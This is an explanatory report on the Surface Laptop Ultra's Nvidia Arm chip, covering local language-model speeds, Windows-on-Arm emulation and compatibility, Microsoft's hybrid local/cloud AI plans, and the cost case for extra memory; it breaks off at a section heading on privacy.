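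A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate groups of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small part of the model called the router picks a few experts in each of these layers. Qwen3-Coder 30B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. All of them have to stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. This design therefore doesn't reduce the memory a model needs, but it greatly reduces the amount of data the GPU reads per token. That suits the N1X, which has a large memory but modest bandwidth.

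gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI stored only the experts in four bits. About 1.5 billion of the parameters used for each token are outside the experts and take 8 or 16 bits each, depending on the version of the model. The GPU therefore reads between 3.4 and 4.9 GB per token, which at 273 GB/s gives a ceiling of between 56 and 80 tokens per second. If all the parameters took four bits, the GPU would read about 2.6 GB per token, and the ceiling would be 107.

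Quantization speeds up generation for the same reason that it saves memory. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2026 conference talk, Kabiri Chimeh reported that a 14B model on the DGX Spark generated 8.4 tokens per second in its original form, close to its ceiling of just under 10, and 20.2 in its NVFP4 version. The NVFP4 version has little more than a quarter of the bits but is 2.4 times as fast, not almost four times, which suggests that other delays start to matter as the model shrinks.

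### Measured speeds

The table compares the ceilings with published measurements for one user and a fairly short text. The ceilings are based on assumed memory bandwidths of 300 GB/s for the RTX Spark machines and 273 GB/s for the GB10 machines.

| Machine and software | Model | Data read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra, Ollama | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 2.0 GB | 149 | 90.9 |
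| Surface Laptop Ultra, Ollama | Qwen3 8B | 5.0 GB | 60 | 44–50 |
| ASUS RTX Spark mini PC, llama.cpp | Qwen3.8 27B | 16.5 GB | 18 | 13.1 |
| Dell GB10 desktop, llama.cpp | Qwen3.8 27B | 16.5 GB | 17 | 11.0 |
| DGX Spark, TensorRT-LLM | Qwen3 14B | 8.3 GB | 33 | 22.7 |
| DGX Spark, llama.cpp | gpt-oss-120b | 3.4–4.9 GB | 56–80 | 55.4 |

The two results for the Ultra come from Wiggers, the results for the ASUS and Dell machines from StorageReview's tests in Voltgrid News, and those for the DGX Spark from Nvidia. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, for which the maximum speed is uncertain, the machines reach between 60 and 83% of the maximum. So the simple division, reduced by about a third, predicts real speeds reasonably well.

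On the Ultra, Qwen3-Coder 30B runs about twice as fast as Qwen3 8B because it reads only about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3 8B is dense and reads all of its parameters. The number of parameters read per token is therefore a better guide to a model's speed on this laptop than the total in its name.

Wiggers also lists the Ultra's memory as LPDDR5X-9400. MediaTek's figure of 300 GB/s is based on that speed, so the laptop's memory is probably about 10% faster than the DGX Spark's. The GPU averaged 33 watts over the whole test, well below the chip's limit, which supports the idea that a laptop's lower power slows generation very little.

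StorageReview's results also suggest that models run faster with more memory bandwidth. The ASUS mini PC was 19% faster than the Dell on the same model, though the two ran different operating systems and may have been given prompts of different lengths. A Corsair desktop with an Intel graphics card that reads its memory at 608 GB/s was faster still, at 19.8 tokens per second.

#### The 120B model

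The DGX Spark, an earlier machine, can be used to estimate how fast the Ultra will run gpt-oss-120b. In Nvidia's 2025 test, the DGX Spark processed a 2,048-token prompt at 1,725 tokens per second and generated text at 55 tokens per second. A 128 GB Ultra should generate about 55 to 60 tokens per second if Windows gives the GPU enough memory. It will probably process prompts more slowly than the DGX Spark because its power limit is lower.

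The software makes a large difference. ServeTheHome got 14.5 tokens per second from the same model on a DGX Spark, using Ollama with its default settings. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* also used Ollama but reports 41 tokens per second, and it processed the prompt at 1,159. Nvidia used llama.cpp, another free program for running models, and its 55 tokens per second is nearly four times ServeTheHome's result on the same hardware.

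Nvidia later reported that further work on llama.cpp had made mixture-of-experts models 35% faster on average on the DGX Spark. The same gain would raise the earlier result to about 75 tokens per second, but gpt-oss-120b may have gained less than the average because it was already close to its ceiling.

LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, tested the DGX Spark with gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 70B and found such models best suited to "prototyping and experimentation rather than production". It warned that software updates might make its results outdated. Its judgment still holds for the dense 70B model, because software updates can't increase memory bandwidth. Given the newer results above, it seems too pessimistic for gpt-oss-120b, at least on a laptop with one user.

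### Long inputs

Short tests can overstate a model's speed, because both reading the prompt and writing the answer slow down as the text grows. When Wiggers gave Qwen3-Coder on the Ultra a prompt of 100,589 tokens, about as long as a novel, the first token of the answer took 146 seconds to appear. The model then wrote 19.7 tokens per second, compared with 90.9 in a short test.

The bandwidth ceiling explains the drop. For each new token, the laptop has to read the KV cache as well as the model's parameters. The cache for this prompt is 9.9 GB, about five times the 2 GB of parameters. Reading both at 300 GB/s allows at most 25 tokens per second, and the laptop reached 79% of that.

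The prompt took so long because each token has to be compared with all the tokens before it. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. At 100,000 tokens, by a rough calculation, the comparisons require about six times as much computation as applying the model's parameters. The laptop processed this prompt at 687 tokens per second.

TweakTown reports that ASUS said its RTX Spark laptops can handle 120B models with up to a million tokens of context. ASUS must have meant a newer model than gpt-oss-120b, which accepts only about 131,000 tokens. Reading a million tokens would take almost ten minutes even at the 1,725 tokens per second that Nvidia measured with a short prompt, and 24 minutes at the speed Wiggers measured.

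Wiggers found that when a prompt exceeds the context length the user has set, Ollama cuts it to about half and records this only in its server log. The model then answers using only the remaining text.

### Writing several tokens per pass

Software can get around the bandwidth ceiling by guessing the next few tokens before the model generates them, so that the GPU can process them in the same pass. This adds little time because reading the parameters takes most of the time.

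In multi-token prediction, as Nvidia describes it, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in a single pass. The main model keeps the proposed tokens until one differs from its own choice, then replaces that one with its own. If the draft model proposes four tokens and only the first two match, the pass produces three tokens instead of one. Because the main model checks every proposed token, answer quality should not suffer.

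Microsoft tested this kind of setup on the Lenovo Yoga 9n, a laptop with the same chip and 64 GB of memory. According to Wiggers, Qwen3.8 27B generated 44.7 tokens per second in a short programming test. StorageReview got 13.1 tokens per second from the same model on RTX Spark without the technique. The Lenovo result is more than twice the maximum of 18 tokens per second for generating one token per pass, and a difference in 4-bit formats could not explain that. If each pass took as long as in StorageReview's test, the model averaged 3.4 tokens per pass.

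That is an unusually good result. On a desktop RTX 5090 graphics card, Nvidia measured gains of up to 2 times for a dense 27B Qwen model and 1.6 times for a 35B mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models tend to gain less because the extra tokens may need different experts, which the GPU also has to read. The gain also depends on the kind of text. A draft model guesses program code more easily than ordinary prose because code is full of predictable brackets, names and repeated lines.

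The Lenovo laptop also kept its speed with a prompt of about 100,000 tokens, running at 44.3 tokens per second. Wiggers recommends its setup, which uses the program vLLM, for work with long texts. Part of the advantage may come from the model, since several recent Qwen models have replaced most of their attention layers with a type whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text.

Serving several requests at once raises the total speed for the same reason, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each request. In Voltgrid News's figures, the ASUS mini PC generated 13.1 tokens per second for one request and a total of 40 for eight, or 5 for each. The gain also depends on the software. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, an owner's post on Nvidia's developer forum, compares two programs running Qwen3-Coder-Next. With one request, Ollama generated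 59 tokens per second and vLLM 75. With eight, Ollama generated a total of 60 and vLLM 289.

### What the speeds mean for chat and for a coding agent

People read about four words, or roughly five tokens, per second. A model that generates text clearly faster than that feels comfortable in a chat, as long as it starts its answer right away. But many current models first write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens, and the user has to wait.

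The table shows how long a 400-token answer (about 300 words) would take, with and without 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it. The first row uses the theoretical maximum speed, and the others use measured speeds.

| Model and setup | Tokens/s | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 120B, at the ceiling | 4.5 | 89 s | 12.6 min |
| Qwen3.8 27B, one token per pass | 13.1 | 31 s | 4.3 min |
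| Qwen3.8 27B, several tokens per pass | 44.7 | 9 s | 76 s |
| gpt-oss-120b, on the DGX Spark | 55.4 | 7 s | 61 s |

All but the first are fast enough for plain chat. With reasoning turned on, the 27B model becomes tiresomely slow unless the owner sets up multi-token prediction, and a dense 120B model is hardly usable for conversation.

A coding agent is more demanding. It reads files, changes them, runs tests and reads the results, and it usually sends the whole history back to the model at every step. An agent might take 20 steps, writing 500 tokens in each and working with a history of about 100,000 tokens. At the speeds Wiggers measured on the Ultra, Qwen3-Coder would need 146 seconds to read the history and 25 seconds to write at each step. The task would take 57 minutes, including 49 minutes spent rereading nearly the same text.

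Software can avoid most of this by keeping the KV cache between steps and processing only the new tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, processing them takes a few seconds, and the whole task takes about 12 minutes. The saving disappears if the agent changes something near the start of its history, because the software then has to process everything after that point again. With the Lenovo setup, which processed its long prompt at 1,033 tokens per second, the same task would take about 6 minutes.

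The laptop handles short programming tasks much more easily than long agent sessions. For a question about one file or a small edit, Qwen3-Coder can write a 500-token reply in under six seconds. Wiggers recommends the Ultra with Ollama for this kind of work. Setting up Ollama takes only an installer and one command to download the model. For long agent sessions to run as comfortably, the laptop needs more careful setup and enough memory to hold the cache.

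## Running Windows software on an Arm chip

The N1X's CPU cannot directly run most Windows programs, because developers wrote them for Intel and AMD processors. Windows 11 includes an emulator called Prism that translates these programs while they run. Most ordinary software works with Prism, though somewhat more slowly. Prism cannot replace a missing hardware driver, so some printers, security tools and online games don't work on Arm laptops such as the Surface Laptop Ultra.

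### Why the programs need translating

Before releasing a program, a developer uses a compiler to turn the source code into instructions for one type of processor. Intel and AMD processors use the x86 instruction set, and Arm processors use a different one. For example, an x86 processor reads the two bytes 01 D8 as an instruction to add two numbers. Arm's 64-bit instructions are all four bytes long, so an Arm processor would treat those two bytes as part of an unrelated instruction.

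The best remedy is for the developer to recompile the program as a native Arm version. This can take a lot of work because a large program usually relies on components from other companies, which also need Arm versions. Nvidia's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* describes a compromise called Arm64EC, in which the developer rebuilds the parts where speed matters most and leaves the rest as x86 code inside the same program.

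Plug-ins are a common problem because a fully native Arm program cannot load an x86 plug-in. A musician who switches to the Arm version of a music program may therefore lose an old instrument or effect. On the Ultra's product page, Microsoft advises buyers to check that their plug-ins, older utilities and specialized drivers are compatible before they order.

### How Prism works

When an x86 program runs, Prism translates each block of instructions into Arm instructions just before it is needed and passes the result to the CPU. Microsoft's developer documentation calls this just-in-time compiling. If the program checks what processor the computer has, it gets a description of an imaginary x86 processor.

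A Windows service stores the translated blocks, so Prism has less to translate the next time. It keeps a separate cache for each program file or shared component. A program running for the first time can therefore reuse translations of a component that another program has already used.

Much of what a program does needs no translation. It opens files and draws windows by calling code in Windows system files, which Microsoft has compiled so that both native and 64-bit x86 programs can use them. Work for the GPU doesn't pass through Prism either, because the graphics driver prepares it for the GPU on any PC. The slowdown from emulation is therefore greatest in programs that depend heavily on the CPU.

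Translated code usually runs slower than native code, even after Prism has stored it. One reason is that x86 processors have stricter rules about the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to other cores. Arm cores may reorder those changes to save time, so an emulator sometimes has to add instructions that keep them in order.

Microsoft originally tuned its Prism emulator for Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. In *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), the company wrote that it had since tuned Prism for RTX Spark as well, but gave no figure for the gain.

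#### Newer instructions

Intel and AMD have extended the x86 instruction set many times, and some programs won't start without the newer extensions. AVX2, for instance, lets one instruction process 256 bits of data, such as eight 32-bit numbers, which is useful in audio, video and games. The N1X's CPU cores work on 128 bits at a time, so Prism needs at least two Arm instructions to do the same job.

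Microsoft added AVX and AVX2 to Prism in an update that reached all Arm PCs with a recent version of Windows 11 by December 2025. The installer for the music program Ableton Live 12, for example, used to stop with a system requirements error, but after the update the program installed and ran normally (Sweetgall, 2025, *Windows on Arm runs more apps and games with new Prism update*). The update also added several smaller extensions, including instructions that manipulate single bits, multiply and add in one step, or convert between number formats (heise online, *Microsoft adds new functions to x86 emulator*). Older 32-bit programs can use the new extensions only if the user turns them on in the program's compatibility settings.

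#### Drivers

A driver is the software Windows uses to communicate with a piece of hardware. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of Windows. Prism translates only ordinary programs, so the hardware's manufacturer has to compile these drivers for Arm. If it doesn't, the device will work only in part or not at all.

### Which programs work

The examples below come mainly from Microsoft's May announcement and Microsoft's *Windows Arm-based PCs FAQ*.

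| How the software runs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Natively on Arm | Microsoft 365, Chrome, Slack, Zoom, Spotify, Photoshop, Premiere, Blender, DaVinci Resolve, Cinema 4D, Cubase |
| Through Prism | MATLAB, Ableton Live 12, the games *Pragmata* and *Fortnite* |
| Not at all, or only with an Arm driver | Windows Fax and Scan, Android Studio's phone emulator, some antivirus and virtualization programs, some printers, some online games |

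Programs can move up the table when they get native versions. Microsoft expected a native version of Ableton Live in 2026, although Windows Latest still listed the program as emulated in June. The same article names Android Studio, which developers use to write phone apps, as one of the few remaining reasons to avoid an Arm PC, because of a problem with testing apps on a simulated phone.

*Expanding the Windows on Arm app ecosystem across key workloads* (2026), a Microsoft blog post from August, counts more than 7,000 verified apps and games. According to Notebookcheck, Microsoft also says that people on Arm PCs spend 90% of their time in native programs. The second figure is weak evidence that the Ultra will suit a particular buyer, because it describes people who had already chosen an Arm PC, probably in part because their programs ran on it. Browsers and office software are also likely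 to take up most of their time. A high share of native use would not help an engineer whose essential measuring device has no Arm driver.

Gaps in Arm support for common hardware and security software are often small. Windows supports most printers, and if the manufacturer's installer fails, Microsoft's *Using software and peripherals on Surface ARM-based devices* suggests adding the printer through Windows Settings. Norton, McAfee and CrowdStrike offer security products for Arm, and Nord, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks offer Arm products for secure network connections. People who rely on assistive technology have more reason to check compatibility. NVDA's developers have adapted the screen reader for Arm, but Microsoft warns that not all assistive programs work as expected.

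According to Microsoft's *ARM-based Surface devices FAQ*, these devices can't run programs that need a version of the OpenGL graphics standard above 3.3. This limit may not apply to the Ultra, because the advice dates from when Arm-based Surfaces had Qualcomm graphics, and Nvidia supplies its own graphics driver.

### Games and anti-cheat software

Many online games include anti-cheat software that looks for programs tampering with the game. It often uses a kernel driver, because cheats could otherwise hide from it too easily. Prism can translate the game but not the driver, so the game won't start or go online. Tom's Hardware notes that some copy protection has the same problem.

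Such a game works only after the maker of its anti-cheat software produces an Arm version and the game's developer adds that version to the game. BattlEye had moved its driver to Arm by June 2024, according to a Microsoft developer blog post from that month. Epic Games later did the same for Easy Anti-Cheat, which hundreds of games use. But Thurrott's *Epic Games Brings Easy Anti-Cheat to Windows 11 on Arm* explains that each developer still has to install the new module, so a game can fail to run even if its anti-cheat system supports Arm.

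Nvidia has pressed publishers to do this work. It told PC Gamer it was helping to bring *Fortnite*, *Valorant*, *League of Legends* and *PUBG* to RTX Spark. In August it said it was also working with Electronic Arts on an Arm version of the Javelin anti-cheat software for games such as *F1 25*. But Windows Central's *Windows on ARM* page reports that one of Microsoft's own biggest game series will not get Arm support, including for its anti-cheat software, until next year.

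Games without this obstacle are more likely to work. Microsoft says that more than 85% of the catalog of Game Pass, its game subscription service, works on Arm PCs, as Windows Central reported when the Xbox app became available on them. This figure counts every title equally, so a few missing online hits would hardly affect it, even though they could account for much of what people play. The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review* (2026) found *Pragmata* and *Fortnite* "perfectly playable" through emulation at the Computex trade fair in June. The trial was short, but it shows that a demanding game can be playable under emulation.

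### CUDA and the AI tools

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for computing on its GPUs, and much AI software depends on it. Laptops with Qualcomm's Arm chips can't use it. For AI developers, CUDA support is probably the most important thing the Ultra adds to Windows on Arm.

A CUDA program has a CPU part, which loads data and hands out tasks, and a GPU part, which does the heavy calculation. Developers can usually keep the GPU part as it is, because the Ultra's GPU belongs to the same generation as Nvidia's current graphics cards, but they have to rebuild the CPU part for Arm. CUDA Toolkit 13.4 lets them do this on an Arm laptop or an ordinary x86 PC. Nvidia released its first preview drivers for this work in July 2026, three months before the Ultra went on sale (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Gets First Developer Drivers*).

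People who only want to run a language model have the easiest time. Ollama and llama.cpp both have native versions for Windows on Arm, and Nvidia links to them from its porting page. It is less clear whether the Windows on Arm version of LM Studio, a popular program that runs models from a graphical window, uses the N1X's GPU. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026) says that LM Studio users can get the company's latest speed improvements for local models. LM Studio's *NVIDIA DGX Spark* announces CUDA support for Arm, but on Linux. Buyers who depend on LM Studio should check, since a model running on the CPU would be much slower.

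Developers who train or modify models need PyTorch, a library that much AI research relies on. It runs natively with CUDA, but Nvidia's installation command fetches a pre-release "nightly" build from the company's server. Nightly builds contain the newest code with little testing, so an update can break something that worked before. In May, Microsoft also listed the training tools Unsloth and Kohya among the software planned for RTX Spark, but Nvidia's porting page has no download for either.

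The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux inside Windows, may fill some of these gaps. On the Ultra it runs the Arm version of Linux natively, so developers should be able to use much of the software already prepared for the DGX Spark, which also runs Linux on an Arm chip. Linux programs that exist only for x86 remain a problem, because Prism translates only Windows programs.

Nvidia's *RTX Spark Developer Preview*, a post on its developer forum, lists several faults in the early software:

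- Copying data from ordinary program memory to the GPU can be slower than it should be.
- Building and testing PyTorch itself can freeze or restart the computer.
- The screen can stay blank for about two minutes while the driver installs, and the user must not switch the computer off.
- Nsight Copilot, an assistant for Nvidia's programming tools, is unavailable.

The slow copying affects programs that still make copies despite the shared memory. Programmers can reduce the delay by reserving memory that Windows cannot move. Nvidia may have fixed some of these faults since the preview.

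### Adobe's work on Photoshop and Premiere

Photoshop and Premiere already ran natively on Arm, so Adobe's work for RTX Spark was meant to make them faster. Nvidia announced in June that Adobe was redesigning both programs and that the updates would arrive in the fall with RTX Spark. *Adobe rebuilt Photoshop and Premiere for NVIDIA's RTX Spark platform* (Moon, 2026) reports that Adobe had also reworked its Substance 3D design tools by the time the laptops reached reviewers.

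Adobe promised "up to 2x faster AI" in *Your creative work, supercharged* (2026). The next day, Nvidia promised "2x faster AI and graphics performance" in a press release, without the "up to". In October, Stout's *Adobe RTX Spark* still presented the figure as Adobe's claim.

Even if the claim of doubled speed is accurate, few users will finish their work in half the time. Microsoft's product page lists two tools that benefit: Photoshop's Remove Tool, which erases objects from a picture, and Premiere's Object Mask, which selects an object in a video. If an editor spends ten minutes of an hour waiting for tools like these, doubling their speed saves five minutes. Adobe's announcement also mentions Generative Fill, which adds new content to a picture, but Adobe has generally run that feature on its own servers, where the laptop's GPU makes no difference.

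### What testers found, and the fixes since

Reviewers of the finished laptop gave different accounts of its software. Barr, who tested it for Gizmodo for more than a week, found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on an x86 computer. He also listed "software bugs and other quirks" among the laptop's drawbacks. Freedman wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* (2026) that Windows on Arm "works better here than ever before", and gave much of the credit to the years of work that Microsoft and Qualcomm had already put in.

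Freedman and Barr can both be right, because Freedman compares the Ultra with earlier Arm laptops and Barr compares it with Intel and AMD machines. Barr's comparison is more relevant to someone replacing an x86 laptop, especially if they play games. Slow loading under emulation will matter very little to someone who works mostly in native programs such as Premiere or Blender.

Barr reported that the long waits continued after the first launch. Prism stores its translations, so a delay on the first run alone would be easy to explain, but repeated delays suggest that the stored translations don't cover everything. Some games create or unpack code while they run, and Prism may have to translate that code again each time. Unpacking a game's data also uses the CPU, and that work runs more slowly under emulation.

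Nvidia has kept updating its drivers since the launch. The French download site TousLesDrivers.com lists an RTX Spark hotfix driver, 621.12, from late October and a regular release, 621.24, from mid-November. On December 1, Nvidia released GeForce driver 621.47, which fixes display problems and problems with laptops waking from sleep, according to WindowsForum's *NVIDIA GeForce 621.47 Driver Supports Path of Exile 2* (2026). RTX Spark has had separate driver packages, so those fixes may not have reached the Ultra yet. New graphics drivers are also unlikely to fix the slow loading that Barr described, because Prism, which handles the translation, is part of Windows. Microsoft would have to make Prism faster or, better still, developers would have to release native versions of their games.

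Nvidia's arrival may encourage more developers to release Arm versions of their software. *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is good for Windows* (Hardawar, 2026) argues that the chip could help Windows PCs in general, even for people with no interest in local AI. An Arm version made for RTX Spark will usually run on Qualcomm laptops too, unless it needs CUDA, so the developer gets a larger market than the Ultra's buyers alone.

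## Microsoft's case for running AI on the laptop

Microsoft wants AI agents on a Windows PC to do routine work with a model on the PC and harder work with a stronger model in the cloud, a combination it calls "hybrid intelligence". *Building Windows for hybrid intelligence* (2026), a Microsoft blog post from the day preorders for the Ultra opened, describes Windows as a platform where agents "can run locally when it makes sense" and use the cloud when they need to.

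The main argument is cost. Developers who pay a cloud provider for every token may hesitate to let an agent try several approaches or search a whole project, a worry sometimes called "token anxiety". A local model has no per-token charge. At the October event, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, promised "unmetered intelligence" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*).

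Microsoft also argues that local AI responds faster and keeps data on the PC. Jacob Andreou, who runs Microsoft's general AI assistant, Copilot, gave the example of a user who needs to file taxes. According to *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026), Copilot would find the necessary files on the laptop without using the cloud, which would make the job cheaper and faster. Many people would also rather not upload their tax files.

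Microsoft has its own reasons to move work off its servers. In *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM*, mniehaus (2026) recalls that when he tried to buy a paid plan for Microsoft's programming assistant, the company was turning away new customers because of "capacity issues". Customers who run a model on their own laptop pay for the hardware and electricity themselves.

### MAI-Code-1.1-Flash

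Microsoft's model for local programming work is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which it first released in the cloud in August 2026. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists the model at 138 billion parameters, more than the 120 billion in the Ultra's advertising. It is a mixture-of-experts model, the type that suits the N1X best, and uses 5 billion parameters per token. It accepts text and images, up to 256,000 tokens at a time.

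Microsoft built the model from a compressed version of MAI-Thinking-1, its reasoning model. It then trained the model on about 2 million artificial agent tasks, from simple to complex. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in more than 150,000 practice environments. The training used the same Copilot software that customers use, so the model should work well with that software's tools.

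At 276 GB, the model's original parameters would not fit in any Ultra. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) reports that Microsoft shrank them to 53 GB by reducing the 16 bits per parameter to an average of about 3.1. Most people use four or five bits at home. Rounding this coarsely can significantly reduce a model's quality, so Microsoft used more bits for some parts of the model than for others. In Microsoft's test on RTX Spark, the smaller version generated a median of 51 tokens per second after an input of 120,000 tokens.

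Although owners can download the parameters, Microsoft's license ties the model to GitHub Copilot, whereas users can build OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b into any program they like. Microsoft launched two successors to its model on November 19, according to GadgetBond's *Microsoft launches MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026), but in late November Copilot still managed only the older model on the user's device.

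### Local models in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store and share code. It is separate from the general Copilot assistant. Developers use GitHub Copilot in a standalone app, on the command line or inside an editor such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

According to Visual Studio Code's *AI language models in VS Code*, running MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on a PC requires an Nvidia GPU with at least 96 GB of memory, including memory it shares with the CPU, and about 55 GB of free disk space. Only the 128 GB Ultra meets the memory requirement. That requirement is much larger than the model's 53 GB, probably to leave room for the KV cache that builds up during a long programming session.

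The user signs in to GitHub, installs llama.cpp, tells VS Code where to find it, turns on an experimental setting and downloads the model. mniehaus tried something similar in the Copilot app on a workstation and spent three hours getting a virtual machine to use his graphics card, because his version of Windows did not support the feature. An Ultra owner would avoid that problem, but mniehaus also had to add Nvidia's CUDA files to llama.cpp by hand and expected to repeat this with every update. He thought Microsoft's instructions needed work.

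Developers can also connect Copilot to a model they run themselves with a program such as Ollama. GitHub added this option to the command-line version in April (*Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models*, 2026) and to the app in June. The option also works with smaller models, so it does not require the most expensive Ultra, or an Ultra at all. GitHub's *GitHub Copilot app support for BYOK* (2026) suggests dividing the work: "Frontier models handle complexity. Local models handle execution." Frontier models are the strongest available, and nearly all run only in the cloud.

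With hybrid intelligence, the software is also supposed to choose between local and cloud models by itself. Nikoletich and Schaefer (2026), in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, present this as the next step for HydraFusion, a GitHub system that coordinates several models. GitHub's *HydraFusion in VS Code and the GitHub Copilot app* (2026) describes how it works. For some tasks, HydraFusion picks one model to do everything. For others, a cheap model drafts a solution, and a stronger model takes over if the draft fails a quality check. HydraFusion can also have a second model criticize the draft, which the first model then revises once.

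A local model would be well suited to writing the first draft, since a draft that passes the check would cost nothing. The saving would depend on how often drafts fail, because a failed draft wastes the user's time and the stronger model still has to do the job.

The version in VS Code is simpler. With the user's permission, the editor's "Auto" mode can send a request to the local model and switch to the cloud if that model cannot respond. According to VS Code, many requests will still go to cloud models. Auto also excludes any local model that runs too slowly on the user's computer, though the user can still select it directly.

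### What shipped and what Microsoft promised

Much of the software for programmers arrived within weeks of the laptop, but features for other users were still only planned. Nikoletich and Schaefer promised automatic routing in GitHub Copilot by the end of October. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) describes the same release as an experimental preview. For the general Copilot assistant, Microsoft said only that hybrid features would come "in the coming months". *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026) reports that Microsoft also plans Windows features that can run on the device or in the cloud.

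| Part of the plan | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud | Available since August |
| Connecting GitHub Copilot to one's own local model | Available since April on the command line and June in the app |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on the PC | Available in VS Code, experimental |
| Automatic choice between the local model and the cloud | Available in VS Code, experimental |
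| Copilot assistant using local files and models | Announced for "the coming months" |
| New Windows features that run locally or in the cloud | Announced |

Microsoft has also released a system, Microsoft Execution Containers, that limits which files, networks and passwords an agent may use.

The tax example relies on features that Microsoft had announced but not released. In its first weeks, the Ultra therefore offered hybrid intelligence mainly to programmers, who had to turn on experimental settings to use it.

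### What a day of tokens costs in the cloud

The Ultra is expected to run gpt-oss-120b at about 55 tokens per second, which would produce 1.58 million tokens in eight hours. Microsoft's figure for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is close, at 51 tokens per second. GitHub also sells MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud, so the price comparison can use the same model in both places.

Users also pay for input tokens, and an agent reads many more tokens than it writes. The comparison site modelcompare.dev assumes 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens for a typical agent step. At that ratio, an agent that writes 1.58 million tokens takes 2,640 steps and reads 31.7 million tokens. Most of this input is text from earlier steps, which cloud providers cache and charge much less for. If 85% of the input comes from the cache, as in an example in copilot-session-usage's *Pricing Reference*, the user pays full price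 for 4.75 million tokens and the lower price for 26.9 million.

The table uses the November prices from GitHub's *How model pricing works*. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, it uses the slightly higher rate charged for new input that the provider stores for reuse.

| Cloud model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.59 | $0.27 | $0.79 | $1.66 |
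| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.95 | $0.54 | $1.90 | $3.39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $11.88 | $2.69 | $15.84 | $30.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $47.52 | $5.39 | $63.36 | $116.27 |

Eight hours of nonstop work by the model Microsoft recommends for the laptop costs $3.39 in the cloud. The same number of tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model from Anthropic, costs 34 times as much.

Even $3.39 is a somewhat high estimate of the saving from one agent. Reading the new input at 1,000 tokens per second would take 79 minutes of the day, and the laptop would also have to wait whenever the agent ran a test. Electricity would reduce the saving by about another 14 cents over eight hours, if the whole laptop draws 100 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs 18 cents.

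### When the extra memory pays for itself

Going from 32 to 128 GB of memory adds $2,200 to the price of the Ultra. The next table shows how many working days a buyer would need to save that much, ignoring electricity and reading time.

| What the laptop replaces | Saving per day | Days to save $2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud, 2 hours of output a day | $0.85 | 2,596 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 8 hours | $1.66 | 1,329 |
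| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in the cloud, 8 hours | $3.39 | 649 |
| The same, with four times the output from parallel requests | $13.56 | 162 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 8 hours | $30.41 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 8 hours | $116.27 | 19 |

At 250 working days a year, 649 days is 2.6 years, or about three including the time for reading. A developer whose agent writes for two hours a day would need more than ten years, far longer than the laptop is likely to be useful.

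The 19-day figure for Fable holds only if the laptop's model can do Fable's work. If it can, the cloud version of the same model can do it too, for $3.39. Switching to that version would save $112.88 of Fable's $116.27, or 97%, without new hardware, and the laptop would save only the remaining $3.39.

The same is true of a hybrid arrangement. A developer who sends every step to Fable would spend $116.27 a day. Routing 80% of the steps to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash would cut that to about $25.96 with both models in the cloud, or $23.25 with the smaller model on the laptop. Routing saves about $90 and local computing less than $3, so most of the financial benefit of hybrid intelligence comes from using a smaller model.

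This also weakens the argument about token anxiety. The bills that worry developers come mainly from frontier models, which would still handle the hardest tasks under Microsoft's plan. A local model does let developers experiment without worrying about usage charges, which may be worth something. But GitHub's paid plans already include an allowance of credits, and users can set a budget of $0 so that work stops when it runs out.

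Cloud prices can also fall after someone has bought the laptop. Microsoft advertised its model as "Better, faster, at a quarter of the cost" in the title of Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), and GitHub's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash available in GitHub Copilot* (2026) put the model's price 73% below its June predecessor's. This cut weakened the financial case for local AI more than any rival's did. At the predecessor's price, the day's work would have cost $12.71, and the extra memory would have paid for itself in 173 days instead of 649.

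The extra memory can still be worth its price for some buyers. The DGX Spark results suggest that several agents working at once might produce four times the output, though the gain would be smaller with long inputs because each agent needs its own cache. Someone who already needs 128 GB for 3D scenes or video can run the local model at no extra hardware cost. A company that forbids its staff to send code to an outside service can't use the cheap cloud model, so its alternative to the laptop is its own server.

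For a buyer who would otherwise have chosen the cheapest Ultra, the relevant price difference is the full $3,300, which raises the figure from 649 days to 973.

### What stays private

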